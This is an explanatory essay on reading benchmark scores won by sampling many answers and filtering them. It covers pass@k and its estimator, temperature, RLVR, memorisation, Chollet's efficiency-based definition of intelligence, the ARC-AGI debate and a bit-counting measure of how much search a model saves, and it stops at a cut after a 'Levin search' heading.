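# Reasoning or search: how to read benchmark scores won by sampling many answers and filtering them

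## Generate-and-filter and the two readings of its success

In generate-and-filter, a program draws many candidate answers to the same problem from one fixed language model, checks each one, and keeps those that pass. The method can raise scores a great deal. In an early demonstration, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

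The model was the same in both cases, and the extra forty points can be read in two ways. On the latent-reasoning reading, they measure an ability that the model already had but used unreliably. On the search reading, they come mainly from trying many candidates and from the outside check, as in any brute-force search.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer ends. Two runs on the same problem can therefore differ from the third word on and end with different answers.

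Temperature, written τ, sets how randomly the program picks each token. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the number by which every score is divided before the softmax. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 these become 94% and 6%, and at τ = 2 they become 67% and 33%. As τ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so every run returns the same answer and a second sample is pointless. At very high τ, all tokens are about equally likely and the output is close to random.

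Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied the cases in between, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from four open models. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model was right at temperature zero and became less reliable as the temperature rose, or it was wrong at zero and its success rate rose to a single peak at some positive temperature and then fell. Repeated sampling helps on questions of the second kind.

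A success rate measures a model at a given temperature and with a given prompt, so a claim that the model cannot solve a problem also applies only to particular settings. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that models solve different subsets of problems at different temperatures, though some hard questions stayed unsolved however many samples the researchers drew.

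### Filters and oracles

The filter selects which samples to keep. For a program, it may be a set of unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For a formal proof, it is a proof checker, and for a maths question with a numerical answer, it can be the answer key.

An oracle is a checker with access to the right answer, such as an answer key or a hidden test suite. Most people who use a model have no oracle, so they must choose one answer by some other means, a step called selection. Selection can do much worse than an oracle. Chen and colleagues drew a hundred samples per problem from Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex. With the unit tests as oracle, at least one sample worked for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and drawing a single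 sample solved 37.7%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, from precision, how often one can identify the correct samples among those generated. If a benchmark score relies on an oracle to pick out the correct samples, it measures coverage.

### The pass@k score

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer to a problem is correct. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

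pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems, which is the same thing as coverage.

If a model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, a single sample will almost certainly fail. A hundred samples give an 18% chance of at least one correct answer, 500 give 63%, and 1,000 give 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. On a benchmark made up entirely of such problems, the same model would score 0.2% with one sample per problem and 86% with 1,000.

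The averaging also hides differences between models. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at k = 1, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At k = 10, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 99.9%. A curve over many values of k is therefore more informative than any single point on it.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw N samples for a problem, count the C correct ones, and estimate. The obvious move is to put C/N in place of p in the formula. Chen and colleagues show that this comes out too low on average. For a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 200, the true pass@100 is 39%, but the plug-in estimate from 200 samples averages only about 33%. Their unbiased estimator is

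1 − binom(N − C, k) / binom(N, k),

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples, picked from the N without putting any back, are all wrong. (If there are fewer than k wrong samples, the fraction is zero and the estimate is 1.) Averaged over the possible values of C, the estimator equals 1 − (1 − p)^k exactly.

None of this shows how large a k is reasonable. The choice matters because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every sequence some non-zero probability has perfect coverage with unlimited samples. A random typist would too, so a high pass@k means little unless we know k and how well a guesser would have done with the same k.

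### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Training can also use this kind of filter. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a base model, the model before this training. For each practice problem, the training program samples several answers, and an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The program then updates the model's parameters to make the token sequences that produced correct answers more probable and those that produced wrong answers less probable. After thousands of problems, the model gives rewarded answers more often on its first try.

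One common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each answer against the others in its group. If every answer fails, there is no difference to learn from, so the model can learn to solve a problem this way only if it sometimes samples a correct answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used groups of eight in their training runs for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On the 1-in-500 problem above, a group of eight contains a correct answer only 1.6% of the time, so the model learns something about how to solve it on roughly one visit in sixty.

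According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. The trained model is then more reliable on its first try but solves fewer problems at least once in 256 tries.

Such comparisons need care when successes are few. Suppose a researcher draws 256 samples before training and 256 after, and finds exactly one success, in the second batch. If training had changed nothing, that success would still have landed there half the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) generalizes this calculation and shows that five successes would all fall in a given batch by chance only about 3% of the time.

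### Where the readings disagree

The dispute arose over program-writing systems, especially DeepMind's AlphaCode in 2022, which sampled up to a million candidate programs per problem. It intensified in June 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) described using GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs for each ARC puzzle. These puzzles are coloured grids whose hidden rule the solver must infer from a few examples. Greenblatt saw the result as evidence that the model does some real learning while it works on a puzzle. Three months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compared the same result with brute-force search, which produces similar curves. From 2025 the argument moved to reinforcement learning, with Yue and colleagues, among others, asking whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

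Yue and colleagues state a strong form of the latent-reasoning reading. They count a problem as within the model's potential scope if any of the k samples is correct, and they treat pass@k at large k as a measure of the model's reasoning boundary. ARC Prize states the search reading, saying that reaching the right answer in the end can make a system look clever, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first."

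Both camps accept the pass@k curves, so the curves alone cannot show which reading is right. But the camps expect different things on four other matters.

If the model is reasoning towards the answer, it should need far fewer samples than a blind search, which enumerates possible programs with no model to guide it. If it succeeds by trial and error, the two numbers should be similar. Greenblatt argues that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, so the programs GPT-4o writes must already be close to the right one. I think even a firm believer in the search reading has to accept this, though they can reply that a well-guided search is still a search. That leaves open how large a reduction in samples should count as reasoning.

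**The soundness of the reasoning behind correct samples.** A check that looks only at the final answer will pass lucky guesses. Picking at random among four options gives a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. If the latent-reasoning reading is right, the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer) should mostly hold up when a person reads it, even on problems that the model rarely solves. If the search reading is right, those rare successes are where bad reasoning should turn up. Yue and colleagues accept that guessing is a real worry in mathematics at large k, and trust code more because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. However, sound reasoning in a correct sample is weaker evidence for the latent-reasoning reading than it seems. It shows that the final answer wasn't a lucky guess, but the model may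 still have found the reasoning itself by luck, once in a thousand tries, with no way to pick it out from the other 999.

**The model's ability to pick out its own correct answers.** Someone who has worked out an answer can usually tell it from a guess. So if sampling brings out an ability the model has, the model should rank its correct answers above its wrong ones clearly more often than chance, without an answer key. If the gain comes from the filter, most of it should disappear when the filter is removed. The Codex-S figures partly support both readings. Choosing by average log-probability beat a single sample by 6.8 points, while the oracle beat it by 39.8, so the model's own probabilities recovered about a sixth of the gain. But log-probability is a crude way to rank answers, and a better method might recover more.

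**Effects of later training.** On the latent-reasoning reading, RLVR should make rare successes regular, and the improvement should carry over to problems outside the training set. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) completes this prediction by stating that if a model keeps failing despite a vast sampling budget, the problem lies beyond the model's boundary and standard RLVR has no success to reinforce. On the search reading, many of the rare successes are unrelated accidents, so rewarding them should teach the model little that works on new problems. The test needs new problems because a model can memorize the answer to a practice problem whether its first success was reasoned or lucky.

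The four may not all support the same reading. A model could need few samples and reason soundly, but be very poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Each reading would then be right about part of what happens.

### Memorised problems

A third possible explanation is that the problem was in the model's training data, which includes web pages where benchmarks and their solutions circulate. If the model has memorised a solution but rarely produces it, a thousand samples may include it even when a single sample does not, without much reasoning or search.

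Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model used in many RLVR studies, reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's exact-completion rate fell to zero.

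Memorisation is hard to rule out because it can look like latent reasoning on all four points. A half-remembered solution may need few samples, its written reasoning may be flawless because a person wrote it, the model may well assign it a high probability, and training can make it reliable very quickly. Wu and colleagues saw something like this last effect. On MATH-500, RLVR improved the Qwen model's accuracy even when the rewards were random. On arithmetic problems the researchers had newly generated, random rewards brought no reliable improvement and only correct rewards gave steady gains.

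A milder form is harder to detect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three school maths questions of a certain type with one that has seen ten thousand. The next question is new to both, but it may require real multi-step reasoning from the first and only the completion of a familiar pattern from the second. New problems of an old type do not remove this difficulty, but they do rule out word-for-word recall. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote all 164 of their test problems by hand. Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from a single programming-contest site.

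## Chollet's efficiency argument against counting search as intelligence

ARC Prize, which runs public competitions on the ARC puzzles, says that memorisation and trial and error can both make a system look more intelligent than it is. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles and later founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, based the case against memorisation on his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. ARC Prize later added the case against trial and error, which needs a premise about computing effort that the original definition doesn't include.

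### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, how efficiently it acquires new skills. In people the two usually go together. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A chess program doesn't need that general ability to learn, because its engineers can write their knowledge of the game into it. Chollet argues that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thought.

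In Chollet's terms, a developer can "buy" skill for a system with prior knowledge or with training data. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ-test question and writes it down as a program, the program's skill comes from the engineer's knowledge, and Chollet credits the intelligence to the engineer. To show what data can do, he describes a lookup table that answers each new input with the stored response to the most similar old one. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game for which the developer can generate unlimited data, but it would be useless for anything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

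### The formula

Chollet designed his measure to discount skill that comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. In his set-up, a system practises on a task and then produces a program that must handle new cases of the task without further help. For an ARC puzzle, the system practises on the few example grids, and the program is the rule that turns an input grid into an output grid.

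He measures information by algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it receives r as input. If r already contains most of s, then H(s | r) is small. Let Sol be the shortest program that solves a task well enough on new cases. The intelligence of a system is then

I = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ].

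- T is a task, and Avg_T is the average over all tasks in a chosen scope.
- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value that whoever makes the comparison places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of practice cases, responses and feedback, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula after which the system solves the task, so a system that succeeds half the time scores lower than one that always succeeds.
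- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it practises. It equals [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] / H(Sol).
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in practice. Each practice step reduces the part of Sol that is still missing, and E is the sum of these reductions divided by H(Sol).
- GD is generalisation difficulty. If TrainSol is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice cases, GD equals H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol). It is zero when the simplest rule that fits the practice cases also works on the new ones.

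Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 200 of those bits and gets 500 from practice, so P = 0.2 and E = 0.5. If GD is 0.35, the fraction in the formula is 0.35/0.7, or 0.5. System B starts with 900 bits and gets 50 from practice. Only 100 bits were missing at the start, so its GD is at most 0.1 and its fraction is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. Both systems solve the task, but B scores at most about a fifth as high as A because its developers supplied most of the solution.

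Nobody can calculate such scores for a real system. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that H is uncomputable and that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of it. H also depends on the programming language used for the shortest program. Changing the language shifts H by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but the constant matters here because GD is a ratio. If its numerator and denominator are 1 and 100 in one language, and another language adds a million to each, GD goes from 0.01 to almost 1. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve Chollet as inspiration but not as a foundation. He also put the definition to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet claims less for the definition than these criticisms suggest. He offers it as a useful guide for research and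 says that other definitions may be equally valid. The formula is still precise enough to show what he counted as efficiency in 2019 and what he left out.

### Where compute comes in

Chollet's measure of intelligence leaves out computing effort. H depends on how long a program is, not how long it runs, so no term reflects whether a system tried twelve candidate rules or a hundred million before it found the right one. Chollet acknowledges that he considered only efficiency in the use of information. He says others could add efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, for instance as a penalty term. To compare two systems fairly, he recommends fixing a level of skill and asking which system reaches it with less experience, with the option of also taking computation into account.

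ARC Prize made compute part of the argument five years later. In its September 2024 post on OpenAI's o1, it said that when accuracy rises with the compute a system may use, one must also compare compute efficiency. A month later, in the joint talk *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, the two founders, Knoop and Chollet (2024), used "efficiency" in different senses. Knoop said that brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence, and that efficiency may be what evolution selected for in early organisms. Chollet still meant how much data a system needs to acquire a new skill. By December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* was using cost per puzzle as a first proxy for efficiency.

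Other writers merge the two senses. Gurevich includes using less compute in Chollet's efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, reports that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than three orders of magnitude, and counts this as support for the 2019 framework. But the survey compares costs, so its finding bears on ARC Prize's later version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces an interactive successor to the puzzles, names compute as a resource that an intelligent system should save. Yet the benchmark scores only the number of moves a system needs in an unfamiliar environment, so computing for an hour between moves does not lower the score.

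The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. GPT-4o needs fewer candidates than a blind search because it has read a lot of code, but the relevant part of that reading counts as priors. A blind search might start with only a domain-specific language (DSL), a small hand-made set of grid operations, and find the same rule from the same examples. It would use far more compute but could still score higher on the 2019 formula.

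Chollet can resist this result because he argues that general learning strategies are part of the intelligence being measured, so a fair test should control only for knowledge of the subject matter. But the formula doesn't separate the two, since P depends on the whole initial system. Anyone applying the definition to GPT-4o must therefore decide whether its ability to write plausible grid programs is subject knowledge or a general learning strategy, and Chollet gives no procedure for deciding.

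### The argument from 100 guesses

ARC Prize describes intelligence as the rate at which a system converts information into action. A system that memorises receives its information in advance, so its success shows little about that rate. The same objection may apply to a system that needs 100 guesses, depending on how the guesses are checked.

Suppose the system submits answers one at a time to an examiner who has the answer key, and stops when one is right. In Chollet's formalism each verdict is feedback, and useful feedback counts as experience. If there were 1,000 equally likely answers, the verdicts together supply about ten bits, which is all the information needed to identify the right one. The system's success therefore came from experience, much as the memoriser's did, and Chollet's objection applies to benchmark scores that rely on an oracle to find the correct sample. Chollet wanted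 to count this kind of help from the start. He listed all-or-nothing scoring among ARC's weaknesses and suggested an interactive test whose score would be the amount of feedback a test-taker needs before it reliably solves new cases. The ARC rules also limited submissions to three per test grid in 2019, and later to two.

Greenblatt's entry is different. His code ran each of GPT-4o's programs on the puzzle's example grids, which every human solver also sees. Running more programs on the same examples uses more compute but brings in no outside information, so the system gets no extra experience. The 2019 definition therefore gives no reason to mark it down for sampling, and the objection applies only if compute is counted as well.

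ARC Prize gives two reasons for counting efficiency. The first is practical: the computation needed for brute-force search grows exponentially, and beating ARC this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. That is a good reason not to rely on brute-force search, but a method that needs a lot of computation may still be intelligent. The second is that people "see" a handful of possible solutions and check them deliberately. This seems to match experience, but people can only introspect on the candidates they are aware of, and ARC Prize itself credits perception with producing the short list. If unconscious processing may narrow the options for a person, training may also narrow them for a language model, though much less sharply if the model still needs thousands of tries.

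### Two arguments in support

Sébastien Ferré, a computer scientist at the University of Rennes, says in *MADIL* (2025) that efficiency is the opposite of brute-force search and that massive generation by language models can be seen as a form of brute-force search. His system looks for the description that compresses the example grids most. It follows a narrow path through the possibilities and usually finds its solutions early on that path, in under a minute on one processor.

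But his account of earlier ARC programs weakens the comparison. He calls their search "kind of blind" because most of them use the output grids only to score a finished candidate. GPT-4o has the output grids in its prompt before it writes a line, so its search isn't blind in that sense, though it resembles brute force in generating many candidates. His system solved only 7% of the puzzles in the 2024 competition, so its efficiency is also hard to compare with that of the higher-scoring language models. Chollet warns that comparing the efficiency of systems with very different levels of skill isn't meaningful. A fair comparison would use only puzzles that both approaches solve.

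OpenAI's o3 model reached a record ARC score in December 2024, at a cost of up to thousands of dollars per puzzle. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the score to massive trialling of predefined operations. They argue that ARC puzzles suit this method because a small, finite set of operations can express every rule, and a solver can test any candidate rule on the examples before submitting an answer. With most problems outside such puzzles, a failed attempt has consequences. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driving mistake can cause a serious accident. A solver can sometimes practise in a simulation, but only where people already know enough about the situation to build one.

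The argument's weak point is its claim about how o3 works, because OpenAI hadn't published its method. Pfister and Jud rely on Chollet's account, and he was also guessing. *Merry Christmas from OpenAI* quotes him as saying that o3 "appears" to search over possible chains of thought and is "presumably" guided by an evaluator model. The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the model differently. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes him as saying that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) and that o3 scaled up the same training. Even if Chollet guessed right, chains of thought in ordinary language are hardly combinations of a few predefined operations. ARC Prize labelled o3's most expensive run "low-efficiency", but it denied that the result was only brute-force compute and called the model a genuine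 breakthrough in adapting to novel tasks.

The point about free tests still holds, because it concerns the puzzles and not o3. A score obtained by checking many candidates is poor evidence about problems where nobody can check candidates in advance, but that limitation is little help in deciding whether the model reasoned on the puzzles themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle and not general intelligence. In 2019 Chollet himself listed among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had shown its scores to predict success at anything else.

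### Greenblatt's replies

A common objection to Greenblatt's reading of his result is that GPT-4o cannot learn anything while it works on a puzzle, because its parameters are fixed after training. Greenblatt answers that a system can be learning whenever some part of its state changes in a useful way. In a language model, this happens in the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt. He adds that ordinary training doesn't change the hardware either, and that what people learn within a minute may be held in temporary brain activity.

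Chollet's formalism supports him here. It requires a system to have some internal state that it updates with new data, with no restriction on where that state is, so a model with fixed parameters could still learn. But changing activations don't show that a model is learning, because they would also change if it were only retrieving something it had memorised. In October 2024, Chollet explained the abilities of language models as this kind of retrieval. He compared a model to a database of small programs, with the prompt as a query, and gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. He said that models could decode it for shifts that are common in online examples but failed for unusual ones, and that more generally they could not adapt to the slightest novelty.

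Chollet's praise for o3 two months later is hard to reconcile with such a sweeping claim, unless o3 is not a language model. He thought it was not one, because he believed it searched. If McAleese's description of o3 is right, Chollet's claim was too strong.

Another objection is that Greenblatt deserves the credit, because he wrote long prompts, worked out how to represent the grids as text and built the surrounding code. He agrees that some of the credit is his, but says that some belongs to the model. He expects that the same code would solve almost nothing with GPT-2 or GPT-3 in place of GPT-4o, because those models can barely program, and that the score would drop less with a model only somewhat weaker than GPT-4o. He also compares this to the moon landing. One could say that it was achieved by humans plus culture, organisations and science rather than by humans, but nobody would conclude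 from this that humans lack intelligence.

Swapping the model is a good test because the sampling and the filter stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the model. But Greenblatt was predicting the results, and a large drop would show only that the model matters. A blind search also fails if someone removes half the operations from its DSL. Similarly, the moon comparison justifies giving the model some of the credit but doesn't establish how much.

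Greenblatt would rather argue about predictions. He asks sceptics to name tasks that a language model with a fairly simple program around it still won't be able to do in the coming years, and says he doesn't know what Chollet would list. This is a sensible way to settle what these systems will be good for, but it would not settle the dispute about search, because a correct prediction about the whole system doesn't show which part was responsible for the result. Greenblatt also concedes that heavy tuning can raise ARC scores in ways that may not carry over to more realistic tasks, which is close to Pfister and Jud's view of the benchmark.

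### Having an ability and using it efficiently

Someone who needs an hour for a crossword that others finish in ten minutes can still do crosswords. Chollet similarly separates a system's "potential", the best skill it can reach on a task after ideal practice, from how efficiently it gets there. On the latent-reasoning reading, success under sampling shows something like potential. A defender of that reading can therefore accept that a model is very inefficient and, by Chollet's standard, not very intelligent, and still maintain that it can reason its way to the answer.

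Efficiency and ability aren't completely separate. Even a random typist succeeds eventually, so anyone who infers an ability from repeated sampling must limit the number of tries, and that limit is a minimum standard of efficiency. The slow crossword solver also makes progress during the hour, whereas independent samples don't build on one another, so the thousandth has the same chance of success as the first. If a model needs many samples, that is therefore some evidence about how it succeeds, as well as about how much compute it uses.

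### Chollet's own proposal of guided search

Chollet has accepted since at least 2019 that search can be part of intelligence. That year he sketched an ARC solver that would write candidate programs in a domain-specific language, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and submit the answers of the best three. The solver would generate and filter candidates without a language model. When he launched the first ARC competition in 2020, he predicted that the winning entries would use program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples, and he reports that they all did.

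By 2024 Chollet was proposing to combine program search with deep learning. Program search is difficult because the number of possible programs explodes with their length. Neural networks are good at fast, approximate judgements, so he wants to use them to suggest rough outlines of programs and to narrow the options the search must consider at each step. He compares this to chess, where a player uses intuition to pick a few moves and calculates only those in depth. He noted that the top ARC entries that year already combined language models with search.

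Greenblatt's entry fits this proposal fairly well, with GPT-4o supplying the intuition and a Python interpreter doing the exact checking. Its success is therefore not evidence against Chollet, who expected such hybrids to do well, but it is also what we would expect if GPT-4o partly works out the rules. The proposal is in tension with the 100-guesses argument, though, because a guided search may well need 100 guesses. The difference between Chollet's recommended route to general intelligence and ARC Prize's example of false intelligence must then be how much the guidance narrows the search, and neither Chollet nor ARC Prize sets a threshold.

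## Counting how much of the search the model saves

One can put a number on how far a model narrows a search. Suppose a sampler produces a correct answer with probability p. It needs 1/p tries on average, and log2(1/p) expresses the same difficulty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of tries. Now take a blind sampler, which picks candidates without any information about the problem, and let q be its chance of success. The model has then supplied

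log2(1/q) − log2(1/p) = log2(p/q) bits,

and sampling and filtering must supply the remaining log2(1/p).

A DSL with 100 operations has 100^5, or 10^10, programs that chain five operations. If exactly one of them solves a puzzle, finding it by blind sampling requires about 33 bits of search. If a language model finds it once in 2,000 samples, 11 bits remain, so the model supplied about 22 and cut the expected number of tries by a factor of five million.

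Both camps can cite these figures. The model supplied two thirds of the bits, but it would score 0.05% with one sample and 63% with 2,000, so nearly all of the score comes from sampling. The two measures differ because each halving of the tries counts as one bit, whether from ten billion to five billion or from two to one, while a benchmark score barely changes until the last few halvings.

Measuring success in bits predates language models. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defined optimization power as log2(1/p), where p is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well as the result achieved. A commenter objected that this leaves out the number of trials. The objection matters here because an exhaustive search through all ten billion programs would also hit the one-in-ten-billion target and earn the full 33 bits. Subtracting log2 of the number of tries fixes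 this by reducing the score for exhaustive search to almost zero.

The count still has two limits. First, it applies to only one problem at a time. If a model solves one problem on every second try and another once in 2,000 tries, it has 1 bit of search left on the first and 11 on the second, but its average success rate of 25% would give 2 bits for each. Second, the count ignores how much computation each try takes. If one sample from the model takes a million times as much computation as one DSL program, a five-million-fold saving in tries is only a fivefold saving in computation.

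### Choosing the blind sampler

The LessWrong post *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states the missing assumption as a default distribution, which gives the probability each outcome would have without the optimiser. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimisation if all eight are equally likely by default, and less if the default already favours the good ones.

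For programs, the choice of default changes the result enormously. Suppose one particular Python program of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, also solves the puzzle above. Suppose too that Python's rules allow 20 possible next tokens on average, and that a designer could add operations to the DSL that shorten the solution to three steps, keeping the total at 100 operations. In every case, the model finds a solution once in 2,000 samples.

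| Blind sampler | Candidates | Bits of blind search | Bits credited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10^500 | 1,661 | 1,650 |
| Random valid code | 10^130 | 432 | 421 |
| DSL, five steps | 10^10 | 33 | 22 |
| Better DSL, three steps | 10^6 | 20 | 9 |

More than 1,200 of the bits in the first row are credit for writing valid Python, which nobody in this dispute doubts the model can do. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even ones a chimpanzee would never find. A programmer who is unimpressed by valid Python is in effect comparing the model with a blind sampler that already writes it.

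The DSL rows have the opposite problem, because the DSL already contains part of the solution. *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (Alford, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how much search a good set of operations can save. The researchers used DreamCoder, a system that looks for recurring pieces in the programs it has found and adds them to the DSL as new operations. DreamCoder began with five grid operations and solved 16 of 36 ARC puzzles involving symmetry. After several rounds of adding operations, it solved 22 in the same search time.

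One of the new operations puts two grids side by side. Doing this with the original five operations takes seven steps: two per grid to mirror it across its diagonal, one to stack the results vertically, and two to mirror the stack back. Choosing seven operations in a row from five takes about 16 bits, while choosing one from six takes under 3. DreamCoder had to find this shortcut by searching. When a person writes it into a DSL by hand, that removes the same 13 bits from the blind search, but the count doesn't include the person's work. This happened on ARC, where *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the progress before 2024 to better DSLs.

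A DSL can also be too narrow. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, note that restricting programs to a DSL reduces expressive power. If the DSL can't express the solution, q is zero and the formula gives an infinite number of bits saved by the model, so the comparison makes sense only for problems that both samplers could solve.

A weak language model avoids some of these difficulties, because both samplers then write the same kind of code. But a weak model may never succeed, and then its success rate is unknown. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from eight Pythia models, an open family that they suspect saw relatively little code in training, and none solved a single problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 7.1% of the problems at least once, and 0.02%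 of its samples were correct overall. Dividing 0.02% by 7.1% gives an average success rate of roughly 1 in 350 on the problems it solved, or 8 to 9 bits remaining. A Pythia model that fails 10,000 times on a problem probably has a success rate below 3 in 10,000 on it, which leaves at least 11.7 bits. Gemma-2B therefore had an advantage of about three bits or more, but these results don't give an upper limit.

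The DSL seems the right baseline for the argument about ARC, despite the human knowledge hidden in it. People who compare sampling with brute force on ARC usually mean a DSL search, and of the samplers in the table, the DSL gives the lowest estimate of how much search the model saves.

### More than one correct program

The example assumed a single correct program. If 1,000 of the ten billion are correct, a blind sampler succeeds once in ten million tries, which is 23 bits of search. A model with the same 1-in-2,000 success rate then saves only 12 of those bits. The model's measured rate counts every correct program, because the filter accepts any of them. Counting only one correct program for the blind sampler therefore overstates the model's saving by ten bits.

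Some of the extra programs are the same rule written differently. Flipping a grid twice changes nothing, so a three-step rule has several five-step versions. Chan and Cotterell therefore group programs that give the same outputs on a fixed sample of inputs and add up the probabilities within each group.

Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* describes a 1974 theorem by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that limits how much the duplicates matter. Up to a constant factor, the shortest program that prints a given string accounts for the whole chance that a random program prints it, so ignoring the longer ones changes the result by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number may be large, and the theorem doesn't apply to a list of equally likely five-step programs, in which a shorter solution gets no extra weight.

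A program can pass the filter without being correct. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples but give different outputs on other inputs, and an ARC puzzle typically has only three examples. The comparison is therefore fair only if both samplers have to meet the same standard, either fitting the examples or getting the test grid right. If the model has to get the test grid right while the blind sampler only has to fit the examples, the count will understate the model's contribution.

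More examples would remove some of the wrong programs. Chan and Cotterell propose an algorithm that picks the input whose output will best separate the remaining candidates, then asks the user for the right output. Suppose the target's group starts with a probability of 1 in 2,000, no rival group has a higher one, and every answer carries at least one bit. Their bound then guarantees that ten questions are enough. Those bits come from the user, so they don't count toward the model's share.

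### The infinite-monkey limit

A model that gives every sequence some probability will eventually solve every problem if it can be sampled without limit, just as a monkey typing at random would eventually type out Shakespeare. Success under sampling can therefore seem worthless as evidence of reasoning.

But pass@k starts to approach 1 only when k is around 1/p, and p is much larger for a model than for a random typist. At k = 1,000, the model in the example has a 39% chance of solving its puzzle, while the blind DSL sampler has one chance in ten million and the random typist one in 10^497. Yue and colleagues likewise point out that uniform sampling over tokens would need an astronomically large k, whereas their base models succeeded at k = 128 or 1,024.

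The premise of the limit may not hold in practice. Yue and colleagues sampled with a top-p setting of 0.95, which at each step discards all but the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a discarded token never appears, no matter how many samples they draw.

A thousand samples cover about ten bits of search, so success at k = 1,000 suggests that the model had narrowed the problem to about ten bits or not much more. How impressive this is depends on how many bits a blind sampler would have to search. That may be 33 or 1,661 bits for a program, but only about ten for a maths question graded only on a short final answer, in which case blind guessing would do nearly as well.

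The limit matters more as k grows. Chollet and colleagues therefore say that a score describes an approach and its compute budget together. They think an 85% score would take 100 million programs per puzzle, compared with Greenblatt's 6,000. That increase adds 14 bits of search without changing the model, so the higher score would not be evidence of a better model.

### Levin search

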